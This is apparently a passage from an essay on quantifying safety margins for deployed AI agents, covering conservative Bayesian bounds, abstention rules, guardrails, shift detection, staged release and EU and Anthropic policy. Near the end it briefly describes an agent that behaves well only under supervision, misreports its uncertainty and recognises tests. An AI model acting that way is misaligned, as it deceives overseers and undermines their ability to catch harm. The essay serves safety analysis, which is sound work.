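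Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that, with 200 summer scenarios, C rises from 0.844 with no winter record to about 0.899 with 1,000 winter scenarios, and then levels off. They also estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Each clean summer scenario can multiply the odds in favour of the claim by at most about 1.001, so 120 of them could raise C from 0.844 only to about 0.86. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives an exact formula for the same three constraints. By that formula, C is 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it, and the 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 160 summer ones. The estimate of 120 is therefore about the right size, but the winter record probably adds closer to two percentage points of confidence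 than five.

The 90% came from scenario statistics. Adverse scenarios, such as those with rain, poor visibility or heavy traffic in difficult light, made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If the car fails more often in adverse scenarios, and its failure rate on each kind of scenario stays the same, the smaller share of adverse scenarios makes summer driving safer. The remaining 10% has to cover every way this argument could be wrong. The car might handle summer glare badly, or the scenarios that cause most of its failures might not be those people listed as adverse.

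The statistics support the direction of the comparison, but no formula derives 90% from 14% and 9%. Someone had to judge how sure to be, and 85% or 95% would have been just as compatible with the statistics.

### Why more winter driving stops helping

In Salako and colleagues' formula, the worst prior puts the assessor's entire 10% doubt about the comparison between seasons on a car that never fails in winter but fails in just over 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Such a car would always have a clean winter record, so no amount of failure-free winter driving is evidence against this possibility.

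Winter driving can rule out a car that is equally bad in both seasons, which also has a probability of 10% in the worst prior. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) shows that once the record has made that possibility negligible, more good evidence from the old conditions reduces confidence. A car that never fails in winter is slightly more likely to have a clean record than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, and this difference adds up over thousands of scenarios. With 200 summer scenarios, C peaks at 0.858 after about 2,200 winter scenarios. After about 5,600, it is lower than if the assessor had ignored winter.

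The worst prior implies that a car that is superb in winter must be inadequate in summer, which few people would believe. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a prior, but the three statements don't exclude it. They suggest treating an absurd worst prior as a sign that the assessor may have left out something she knows.

One possible addition is that summer is no worse than winter with 90% confidence *whatever the winter rate is*. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this *unconditional improvement*. With it, more winter driving always helps, and as the winter record grows, C approaches

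0.9(1 − 0.0001)^n / [0.9(1 − 0.0001)^n + 0.1(1 − 0.001)^n].

With no summer driving, this ceiling is exactly 0.9. Even a perfect, endless winter record can't make the assessor more confident about summer than she is in the comparison between the two seasons. With 200 summer scenarios, the ceiling is 0.915.

The stronger statement needs its own justification. It is reasonable when engineers add an independent safety monitor, because the monitor should help however good the original system was. It is less clearly reasonable for the change of season. If the car almost never fails in winter, it presumably copes well with rain, so less rain is a weaker reason to expect a safe summer.

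### No prior is worst for every question

The worst prior depends on the question, so Zhao and colleagues warn against finding it once and reusing it for everything to save work. A prior that is worst for one question gives results that are too optimistic for others.

The summer record alone shows that the worst prior depends on the question being asked. Suppose the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 and has seen 200 clean scenarios. If she asks how confident she can be that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior puts the remaining 20% just above 1 in 1,000, because that is the hardest to detect of the rates that would make the claim false. If she asks for the expected failure rate instead, the worst prior puts the 20% at about 5.5 in 1,000. This higher rate raises the average more, even though the clean record makes it less likely.

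| Question | With the right worst prior | With the other question's worst prior |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Highest expected failure rate | 5.2 in 10,000 | 2.6 in 10,000 |

Both mistakes make the car look safer than the assessor's statements justify. An error of this kind can only be towards optimism, because by definition no admissible prior gives a worse result for a question than that question's worst prior. It is also easy to make, since an assessor who deliberately chose a pessimistic prior has little reason to suspect that the result is too optimistic.

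Before looking for the worst prior, the agent's developer should therefore decide whether the 1% limit applies to the expected failure rate or to the chance of a bad deployment. If both matter, she has to do two calculations.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

A conservative calculation can also mislead if the data leave out something important. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Some logs record which kind of failure occurred, and others record only that the monitor failed.

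The two kinds of log support the same confidence until the first failure. In one example, an assessor had reached 95% confidence after about 900 billion correct decisions, and then the monitor failed once. To regain 95% confidence, she would need about ten trillion more correct decisions if she knew the type of failure, but about a thousandth as many if she knew only that a failure had occurred.

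An assessor is much easier to reassure when she doesn't know which kind of failure occurred. Some admissible priors allow a good monitor to miss dangers occasionally but almost never to raise false alarms. Under such a prior, one false alarm is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who doesn't know that the failure was a false alarm can't draw this conclusion, so her worst case is milder. If an assessor's statements allow for good monitors that never raise false alarms, a single known false alarm reduces her lowest confidence to zero, and no later record can restore it.

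Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees only that no admissible prior gives a worse result from the same data and the same model of failure. When logs don't record each failure's type, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of types and reporting the lowest answer. Two failures of unknown type, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. A better remedy is for the agent's developer to keep fuller logs, which could record what kind of task each failure occurred on and what the agent did wrong.

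The assumption that tests are independent needs the same caution. A long run without failures may only mean that easy conditions persisted. Salako and Muhammad show that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, her worst-case confidence first rises as tests without failures accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. If she is nearly sure that the tests are independent, her doubt has little effect for a long time.

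### How much depends on the 90%

An obvious objection to the whole approach is that the constraints are themselves guesses. The method guarantees that no admissible prior gives a worse answer, but if the 90% is wrong, the true state of affairs may be worse than anything the calculation allows for. Salako and colleagues' formula shows how much depends on this figure. In each row of the table, the car has a clean record of 1,000 winter scenarios:

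| Confidence that summer is no worse than winter | Lowest confidence in the claim after 200 summer scenarios | Summer scenarios needed for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.765 | 1,330 |
| 85% | 0.807 | 1,050 |
| 90% | 0.847 | 740 |
| 95% | 0.885 | 370 |
| 100% | 0.922 | 0 |
| Winter record ignored | 0.827 | 900 |

Moving from 85% to 95% cuts the summer testing by almost two thirds, but an assessor can't determine from the scenario statistics which figure to use. Below about 87%, including the winter record gives a worse result than ignoring it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar sensitivity for a car moving to a new city after 69 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is certain that the new city is no worse needs no further driving there. If she is 99% sure, she needs 19 million miles, and if she is 80% sure, she needs 170 million.

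The objection is correct, and the guarantee is only as good as the statements behind it. Defenders of the method reply that every Bayesian analysis relies on guesses, and that a few stated guesses are easier to challenge than a complete prior. Someone who draws a smooth curve over all possible failure rates, often chosen for mathematical convenience, makes a claim about every one of those rates. Salako and colleagues' assessor makes three claims, and each needs its own evidence. For a software update, for instance, she could look up how often similar updates had made similar systems less reliable. Where no such record exists, Salako and Muhammad recommend the formal procedures for questioning experts used in nuclear risk assessments.

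This is a good reply, but it shows only that people can examine the guesses, not that the guesses are right. It also fails if the assessor picks whichever statements give the best result, which Salako and colleagues call "an unethical and dangerous practice". An assessor who can't choose between 85% and 95% should publish the results for both, or plan for the 1,050 scenarios needed at 85%.

The agent's developer can benefit from stating her guesses separately even before she has data. Suppose she is 90% sure that at most 8% of tasks will be unusual, and 90% sure that deployment will at most double the agent's failure rates. If both are true, the agent only just stays within its limit. Each statement has a 10% chance of being false, so the probability that both are true is at least 80%, whether or not they are independent. Showing that they are independent would raise this figure only to 81%,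 so that assumption isn't worth defending.

If colleagues in sales and engineering persuade her to lower her confidence in each statement to 80%, the guaranteed figure drops to 60%, which is a strong reason to run a pilot before a full release. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) extends this idea by using each period of safe operation to justify a larger release.

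## Acting when deployment goes beyond what the margin covers

The developer sets all of these margins before release, and any of them can fail if deployment includes a kind of task that never came up in testing. Two agents might have the same test results, each failing on 0.198% of tasks, even though one would always succeed at the new kind of task and the other would always fail.

If new tasks make up a share v of deployment and the rest of the mix stays the same, the second agent's failure rate is

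v + (1 − v) × 0.00198,

which reaches 1% when v is 0.8%. So one new task in 125 uses up the whole margin, even though the agent could bear an 18.4% share of unusual tasks. Ten thousand tests without a task of this kind put a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on its share of the reference distribution. They put no bound on its share after the company adds a tool or finds a new type of customer.

Methods that only reweight test data can't account for tasks that were absent from testing, because they give those tasks a probability of zero. A total-variation ball allows for new tasks but counts all of them as failures. With a radius of 1%, even an agent that never failed in testing would have no margin left.

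The developer therefore also has to plan what the agent will do when given an unfamiliar task and how quickly people will notice that conditions have changed.

### Declining some of the tasks

Abstention means declining to act, or handing the case to a person or a safe fallback. A simple rule for when to abstain compares how common each kind of task was in testing with how common it is likely to be in deployment. Let p_k be the share of kind k in testing and q_k its predicted share in deployment. The agent attempts a task of kind k with probability

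a_k = min(1, d × p_k / q_k)

and hands over the rest. The developer chooses the number d. Since q_k × a_k is never more than d × p_k, the share of all deployment tasks that the agent attempts and fails is

Σ q_k a_k r_k ≤ d × Σ p_k r_k = d × (failure rate in testing),

where r_k is the failure rate on kind k. If d is 5.05, the agent's safety factor, this share is at most 1%.

The guarantee holds regardless of which kinds of task cause the failures. Offering the same guarantee with a rule that attempts more tasks requires knowing which kinds those are. The agent never attempts a kind of task that didn't come up in testing, because p_k = 0 for that kind.

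Suppose the developer predicts that 30% of tasks will be unusual. The agent attempts all the ordinary tasks but only 34% of the unusual ones, leaving about 20% of all tasks to people. The agent's failures come to 0.58% of all tasks, well below the 1% limit, because the rule allows for the possibility that every failure in testing was on an unusual task. A developer who trusts the separate failure estimates of 5% for unusual tasks and 0.1% for ordinary ones could let the agent attempt 62% of the unusual tasks and still meet the limit.

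Whether the agent should abstain at all depends on how bad handing over a task is compared with failing at it. The test results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.9% on unusual tasks, if all the failures were on those tasks. If handing over a task is less than about a tenth as bad as a failure, the value of d that minimises the worst-case loss leaves nearly all the unusual tasks to people. If handing over is worse than that, the agent should attempt them all.

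The rule needs a forecast of the mix of tasks in deployment, which the developer doesn't have. If a kind of task turns out to be twice as common as she predicted, the bound can double. The rule also assumes that the failure rate on each kind of task stays the same, and that the agent can recognise when a task is of a new kind.

### Knowing when to ask

The agent doesn't have to recognise every unfamiliar task. Suppose 3% of deployment tasks are of a new kind on which it always fails. It stays within its limit if it hands over at least 73% of them to people. But if it also hands over 5% of familiar tasks by mistake, people receive about 70 of every 1,000 tasks, and the agent could have done more than two thirds of those itself.

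A developer can't measure the 73% in advance, because she has no examples of the new kind. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment that shows how badly detection can go. An agent was trained to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies skilfully, but it ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. Its training was equally compatible with the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the wall.

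The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level, and compared ways of deciding when to do so. Two simple methods gave the best scores for a given number of requests: asking for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability, and asking at random at each time step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing levels at random. Asking at random at each step probably works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask. Plaut points out that this is useful only because running to the wall does no harm.

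Results for language models are more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gives its chosen answer helps predict whether the answer is right, especially in more capable models. In models trained for chat, however, these probabilities don't match how often the answers are right. A developer can use them to rank tasks by how doubtful they are, but has to set the cut-off from actual results.

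In another experiment, 12 language models each carried out 144 tasks that involved using tools. Adding instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. Merely telling the models that they could quit raised the safety score by 0.17. This is a large benefit for a few lines of text, although the scores came from another language model. The experiment also did not include a prompt that asked for care without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may have come from the reminder to be careful.

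*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes the point that an agent allowed to ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask. Plaut reports a theorem about agents that can make permanent mistakes but can ask a mentor what to do. Under certain assumptions, the agent can perform nearly as well as the mentor in the long run while asking less and less often. The main assumption is that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as they become less similar. The agent must also be able to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. By most measures, for example, a worktop with a vase on it is very similar to an empty one, even though an action that is safe on the empty worktop could break the vase.

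A second theorem covers the case where nobody is available to help but the agent can fall back on a safe action. The agent acts only in situations within a set distance of familiar ones, so that a mistake can't do too much harm, and it stops acting in any group of these situations once it has enough evidence of bad results there. In less familiar situations it always takes the safe action, even though it might have done well in some of them. This works if results change gradually with distance and the situations arise independently from a fixed distribution. The agent learns nothing from the tasks it declines, so one that is too cautious stays that way. Some systems also have no safe fallback. A coffee robot can stop moving, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't do so safely.

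### Uncertainty that grows away from the training data

An agent that asks for help when uncertain needs to become more uncertain in unfamiliar situations, but neural networks often don't. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and updates it on the training data. A new input normally has no effect on the resulting distribution. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs.

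For a yes-or-no prediction, they make the prior probability of a set of weights proportional to the product, over all these inputs, of

P(yes | input, weights) × P(no | input, weights).

This quantity is 0.25 if the weights give each answer a 50% chance, but only about 0.01 if they give one answer a 99% chance. The prior therefore favours weights that give the two answers similar chances. For a familiar input, the labels in the training data pull the prediction back towards the right answer. An input unlike anything in training has no labels nearby, so the prediction stays more uncertain.

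Slavutsky and Blei argue that distance from the training data is a poor measure of risk by itself. A model trained on cases near the boundary between yes and no can probably handle cases far from it, but a model trained only on extreme cases may do badly near the boundary. Their method is meant to learn which shifts make predictions worse.

The method needs examples of shifts, but none exist before release. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small samples from the training data, some of which have an unusual mix of inputs by chance. They then look for weights that perform consistently across all the samples. They prove that, with enough samples, at least one is likely to be close to the deployment mix, provided that every kind of input in deployment also occurred in training. If some kinds didn't, the proof applies only to the rest.

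The number of samples needed can be enormous. If the agent's developer drew samples of 20 tasks from the test mix, about one in 19 would contain two unusual tasks (10%). Only about one in 535,000 would contain six (30%), and none would contain a new kind of task. Slavutsky and Blei used 10 to 30 samples in their experiments.

The new method still performed well. In one artificial test, the training data had a gap in the middle of the range. The method got 90% of predictions right, the same as the best of three earlier methods, but its probabilities were more accurate, with an average error of 0.011 compared with 0.018. It was also the most accurate in all six experiments on photographs, including one in which 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were blurred.

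The experiments on real data measured the accuracy of the predictions, but not whether the model could identify when it was likely to be wrong. The training data also included some examples of the shifted kind, usually 10%. The results are therefore evidence that the method helps with a large shift in the mix of examples, but they don't show how it would respond to a kind of task absent from training.

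### A limit on harm for each action

Uncertainty about an action can also come from disagreement between explanations of the same data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, the others can outweigh the one who is right. Using the most pessimistic prediction instead is safe, but a single implausible theory can then block every action.

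Their solution is to use the most pessimistic theory among those that are still plausible. Each theory has a posterior probability, based on its prior probability and the data so far. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over plausible theories of P(harm under that theory).

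The bound holds at every moment with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The data don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. A guardrail can calculate the bound before each action and block the action if the bound is too high.

Suppose a developer considers two theories about a new kind of task. In the first, the agent fails on every such task, and in the second, it does as well as on ordinary tasks. She gives the first a 0.5% probability. The average chance of failure is then 0.6%, so a guardrail that uses averages lets the agent attempt the task. A guardrail with α below 0.5% treats the pessimistic theory as plausible and blocks the task. To be 95% sure that the bound holds even if this theory is true, the developer needs α below 0.025%, and she has to choose it without knowing which theory is true. If nobody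 has thought of the true theory, it has no prior probability and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game with ten options and up to 25 rounds. Each option paid a random reward, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every option, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom intervened, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The experiment shows that the choice of α matters a lot, but not that the more complicated guardrail is better.

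It also shows why the threshold for a single action has to be strict. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions is 93%. To keep the risk to 1% per task, an agent that takes 25 actions per task needs a threshold of about 0.04% per action.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. Nobody knows how to limit the amount of harmless activity that such a guardrail would block. Calculating the posterior probabilities and finding the most pessimistic plausible theory could take too long to do before every action, and a complete theory of the world may be too large to work with. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, probably written in ordinary language. A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose harm the network underestimates.

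### Correcting a safeguard during use

The developer can also use results from deployment to adjust a safeguard. A conformal margin fixed in advance covers only the shift she allowed for. Adaptive versions change the cut-off as results come in, producing larger sets of possible answers after a miss and slightly smaller ones after a success. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* that such methods can handle any continuing shift. But the methods guarantee only how often the sets contain the right answer over the whole period, so many of the misses could fall in the same week. They also need the right answer after every prediction, which for the agent would mean checking every task.

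Kasa and colleagues propose a version that doesn't need the right answers. It measures the entropy of the model's predictions on deployment data and enlarges the prediction sets when entropy is high, since predictions tend to be less certain after a large shift. This brought coverage close to the target on most of their image datasets, but not under the most severe shifts, and it has no statistical guarantee. It also doesn't help when a model is confidently wrong. In its basic form, the method enlarges the sets only if a high percentile of the entropy exceeds 1, which can't happen when a model has only two answers to choose from.

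*Available Guardrails* compares what different corrections can achieve, using a system that sorts requests to a virtual assistant. The system answers only when its confidence is above a cut-off, and the target is for at least 90% of its answers to be right. When the researchers raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% and kept the old cut-off, only 75.3% of answers were right. They also created a conditional shift by turning some of the system's confident right answers into wrong ones.

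| Change | Correction | Answers that were right | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the exact new mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with an estimated mix | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional shift of 5% | New labelled data | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional shift of 10% | New labelled data | None given | 0% |

Reweighting corrected the mix shift but left more than half the requests unanswered, and it missed the target when the researchers had to estimate the new mix. It can't correct a conditional shift, because the inputs look the same as before. Correcting a conditional shift takes new labelled data, and at 10% even that data couldn't support a cut-off that met the target.

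The number of labels needed to show that a system is within its error limit rises steeply as its true error rate approaches that limit. *Available Guardrails* considers a system whose error rate must be shown to be below 10% for each of 50 groups of requests. For an 80% chance of passing, each group needs 450 labelled answers if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. A developer whose system is only just within its limit after a shift may therefore be unable to prove it in time.

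### How long it takes to notice

Someone has to notice the shift before anything can be corrected. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested shift detection on four classifiers that flag harmful messages to language models. A monitor compared each classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones and raised an alarm if the two distributions differed too much. Each of the 800 runs began with 500 harmless messages, followed by 300 of another type, such as reworded harmful requests.

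The monitor correctly detected the change in 86.8% of runs. In the others, it raised an alarm too early or also raised one on a comparison stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, it took 40 messages on average to detect the change, with averages ranging from 24 to 94 across combinations of classifier and shift. If the agent failed on 40 tasks in a row before anyone noticed, it would use up its allowance of failures for 4,000 tasks.

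These changes were also unusually easy to detect, because harmless messages suddenly gave way to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only 20% of messages changed, the same kind of monitor needed about 365 messages to detect the shift. When 12% changed, it caught the shift in 55% of runs and took about 1,400 messages. False alarms are also a problem, because a team that gets many of them may start to ignore them. When Leong gave one classifier harmless messages from five different sources, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

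Leong also tried to correct the classifiers after an alarm by reweighting old examples to resemble the new messages. For three of the four, this had almost no effect and produced no error message. The program that estimated the weights could separate old messages from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. This was partly because it had hundreds or thousands of measurements per message but only a few hundred messages, so it could easily find meaningless differences. Reducing the measurements to 32 raised one classifier's coverage from 56% to 89% on one type of shift. But if the new messages really are unlike all the old ones, no choice of weights can make the old ones representative.

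Monitoring inputs can't reveal a purely conditional shift, so people have to check results. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor that checked 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% conditional shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. As calculated earlier, the agent's developer would need to check about 365 tasks to detect the smallest shift in outcomes that brings the agent to its limit. If she checks 5% of tasks, the agent will have done about 7,300 by then and failed about 73 of them.

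### Expanding use in stages

How much a delay matters depends on how widely people are using the system. A developer can therefore start with a small release and expand it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalise this common practice as "confidence bootstrapping" in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. As Salako and Muhammad describe it, conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower bound at each stage on the probability of operating without failure over a limited future period, and this bound determines how far the release can expand.

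*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies the same reasoning to aircraft. An aircraft type may make hundreds of millions of flights over its lifetime, but might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. The test flights can't justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but they can help to justify confidence in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those six months are safe, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

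Suppose the agent's developer is 90% sure that it never makes a certain serious mistake, such as deleting a customer's records. She has no justified view of how often it would make this mistake if she is wrong. After r tasks without the mistake, the highest chance of at least one in the next n tasks is

max over p of 0.1(1 − p)^r [1 − (1 − p)^n] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)^r],

where p is the unknown chance of the mistake on each task. For a long record, the result depends only on how large the next stage is compared with the record:

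| Next stage | Highest chance of a serious mistake |
|---|---|
| Any size, with no record | 10% |
| Ten times as many tasks as the record | 7.3% |
| As many tasks as the record | 2.6% |
| A tenth as many tasks as the record | 0.4% |

She could therefore double the agent's total experience at every stage and keep the risk in each later stage at or below 2.6%. The chance that the agent will make the mistake at some point is still as high as 10%, however she releases it. Releasing it in stages limits how many times this happens before someone can intervene. If the agent makes the mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a release with 100,000 tasks in the first week would produce about 100 mistakes, while a first stage of 1,000 tasks would produce about one.

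An early stage can also reveal new kinds of task. If none appear in about 375 tasks, the 95% upper bound on their share is 0.8%, which would break the agent's limit if it failed on all of them. This bound applies only to customers like those in the first stage, and a new product's first customers are often enthusiasts who don't resemble later ones. Each expansion can bring a new shift, so the developer should expand into a new industry more slowly than it adds similar customers.

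The method also needs someone who will stop the expansion when something goes wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how badly an assessment made before operation can fail. The aircraft stayed in service after its first fatal crash in October 2018, and a second followed less than five months later.

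### Harms that stages can't contain

If a single occurrence of a harm would be a catastrophe, a staged release reveals the problem too late. In the worst case, the developer's full 10% doubt applies to the first task. Ruling out rare but severe harms through safe operation also takes too long. Strigini (2021) notes that 100 vehicles would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years at 25 miles per hour to cover the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires for self-driving cars. Records from the early stages can support confidence in a short further period of limited use, but not a claim that the system is safe in unlimited use.

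Some harms spread faster than anyone can respond. If every copy of an agent has the same fault and a change to a popular website triggers it, all customers may be affected within minutes. The earlier stages would have given no warning, because the website hadn't changed yet. Other harms appear too slowly to be noticed before a stage ends. A hidden security flaw in code that the agent wrote might not cause damage for a year, and until then the developer would count the task as a success. Each stage therefore has to last longer than failures usually take to appear, which may be impractical for a product with frequent updates.

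A system that behaves well only under close supervision could also build a clean record in the early stages and cause harm once supervision loosens. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, so abstention isn't a reliable defence either. For harms like these, the developer needs to restrict the agent's possible actions before its first task, for example by denying it permission to delete records.

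## Writing the margin down and judging it

Someone other than the developer, such as a manager, customer or regulator, usually has to decide whether a margin is large enough. This reviewer can learn very little from the statement "The agent has a safety factor of 5", because the same factor might be ample for a company whose staff supplied the test tasks and too small for the 15% of customers who buy the agent for their difficult cases.

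The reviewer needs to know the limit, the measured failure rate, and which shifts the developer considered. She also needs to know how the developer represented those shifts, where each number came from, and what the calculation leaves out.

The source of each number matters because some sources are much more reliable than others. The measured rate of 0.198% comes from tests. A cap on the share of unusual tasks comes from a control that the deployer operates, and 90% confidence in a claim comes from someone's judgement. A radius of 0.05 nats may have no source. If the statement labels each number with its source, the reviewer can see which ones to question and can redo the arithmetic with different values.

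### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, the EU asks developers of the most advanced models to include a safety margin for systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks or from people losing control of a model.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, the margin must be appropriate for the risk and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for instance if a model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because the testers didn't bring out everything the model could do. Safeguards may fail because people get round them or switch them off.

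Measure 4.1 gives no size for the margin and no method for calculating it. Developers don't have to estimate the risk as a number, since the Code also accepts ratings such as "moderate" or "critical". Nobody can calculate from such ratings how far conditions would have to change before a moderate risk became critical. However, the Code also asks for measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, so a developer could state the margin as the distance between a model's test score and the score that defines the next tier.

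Other parts of the Code help a reviewer more. Before releasing a model, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that describes the margin and explains the assumptions about how people will use the model. The report must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For the agent, one such condition would be a share of unusual tasks above 18.4%. Samwald and colleagues also mention the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, which a record of earlier forecasts can show.

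The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, and confirms that following the Code is an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers can also use other methods, and Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

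The Act itself is binding. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, obtaining access to models or recalling them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models that were already on the market, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the start of enforcement. A developer may therefore have to defend a margin to a regulator that can recall its model, when neither of them has an official figure to compare the margin with.

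### What company policies say

The evaluation group METR wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for companies that want to follow the Code. Its paragraph on margins repeats the three uncertainties from Measure 4.1 and adds no number. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so this paragraph isn't a recommendation.

The template suggests quick tests at every doubling of effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts improvements in algorithms. A developer who follows this schedule needs a margin that covers up to a doubling since the last test. The template's August 2025 version also gives an example of a limit, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer still has to estimate the risk and decide how far below 10% the estimate should be.

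Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a "6x scaling buffer", a sixfold allowance for further increases in scale. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques did not allow it to predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions in future.

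The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies on arguments instead. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't cause particular kinds of catastrophe. It sets no numerical margin for the Risk Reports in which Anthropic assesses its own models. Anthropic explains that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

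Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses many of its conclusions in words. It describes unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If these phrases mean 2% and 60%, the chance of unmitigated harm is 0.8%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 4.5%. Both readings seem reasonable, so a reviewer with a 1% limit couldn't tell from the words alone whether the risk was within it.

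The Risk Report is more useful on what might be wrong with its own analysis. Its listed limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would undermine the reason Anthropic gave in 2024 for accepting rough predictions.

### Fixed factors and calculated probabilities

Structural engineers have long disagreed about whether to use a fixed safety factor or calculate the probability of failure. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces numerical safety factors to the nineteenth century, when the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. A bridge with this factor is calculated to carry twice its expected maximum load.

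The main argument against a fixed safety factor is that it doesn't account for how much loads and strengths vary. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1961) treats the factor as strength divided by load. Both vary, so the factor has a distribution of values. The paper concludes that no single value has engineering significance, except as a measure of where the distribution is centred, and that the probability of failure should replace the factor.

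For example, suppose that two bridges each have a strength that is typically twice the load, and that the natural logarithm of this ratio follows a normal curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.2 for the first bridge and 0.4 for the second, the chance that the load exceeds the strength is about one in 3,800 for the first and one in 24 for the second. An engineer who reported only the factor of 2 would make the bridges look equally safe.

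Hansson's reply is that much of what a factor protects against has no meaningful probability. He lists five standard reasons for using one, and all of them have counterparts in the agent's deployment:

| What may go wrong in a structure | Counterpart for the agent |
|---|---|
| Loads are higher than expected | More tasks are unusual |
| Materials are worse than expected | The agent fails more often on the same kind of task |
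| The theory of how the structure fails is imperfect | Two kinds of task are too few to predict failures |
| The structure fails in an unknown way | A new kind of task appears |
| Someone makes a mistake | The program that grades the tests has a bug |

Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with probability distributions, but they seldom have enough data on the extremes. Two distributions may fit the same measurements equally well but give very different chances of a very weak component. The agent's developer had the same problem when she knew the average share of unusual tasks but not how likely extreme shares were.

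The other three reasons are harder to capture in a calculation because they concern errors in the calculation or its assumptions. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. An analysis finds that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they were expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would still include them, because the analysis could be wrong and leaving them out would then be disastrous.

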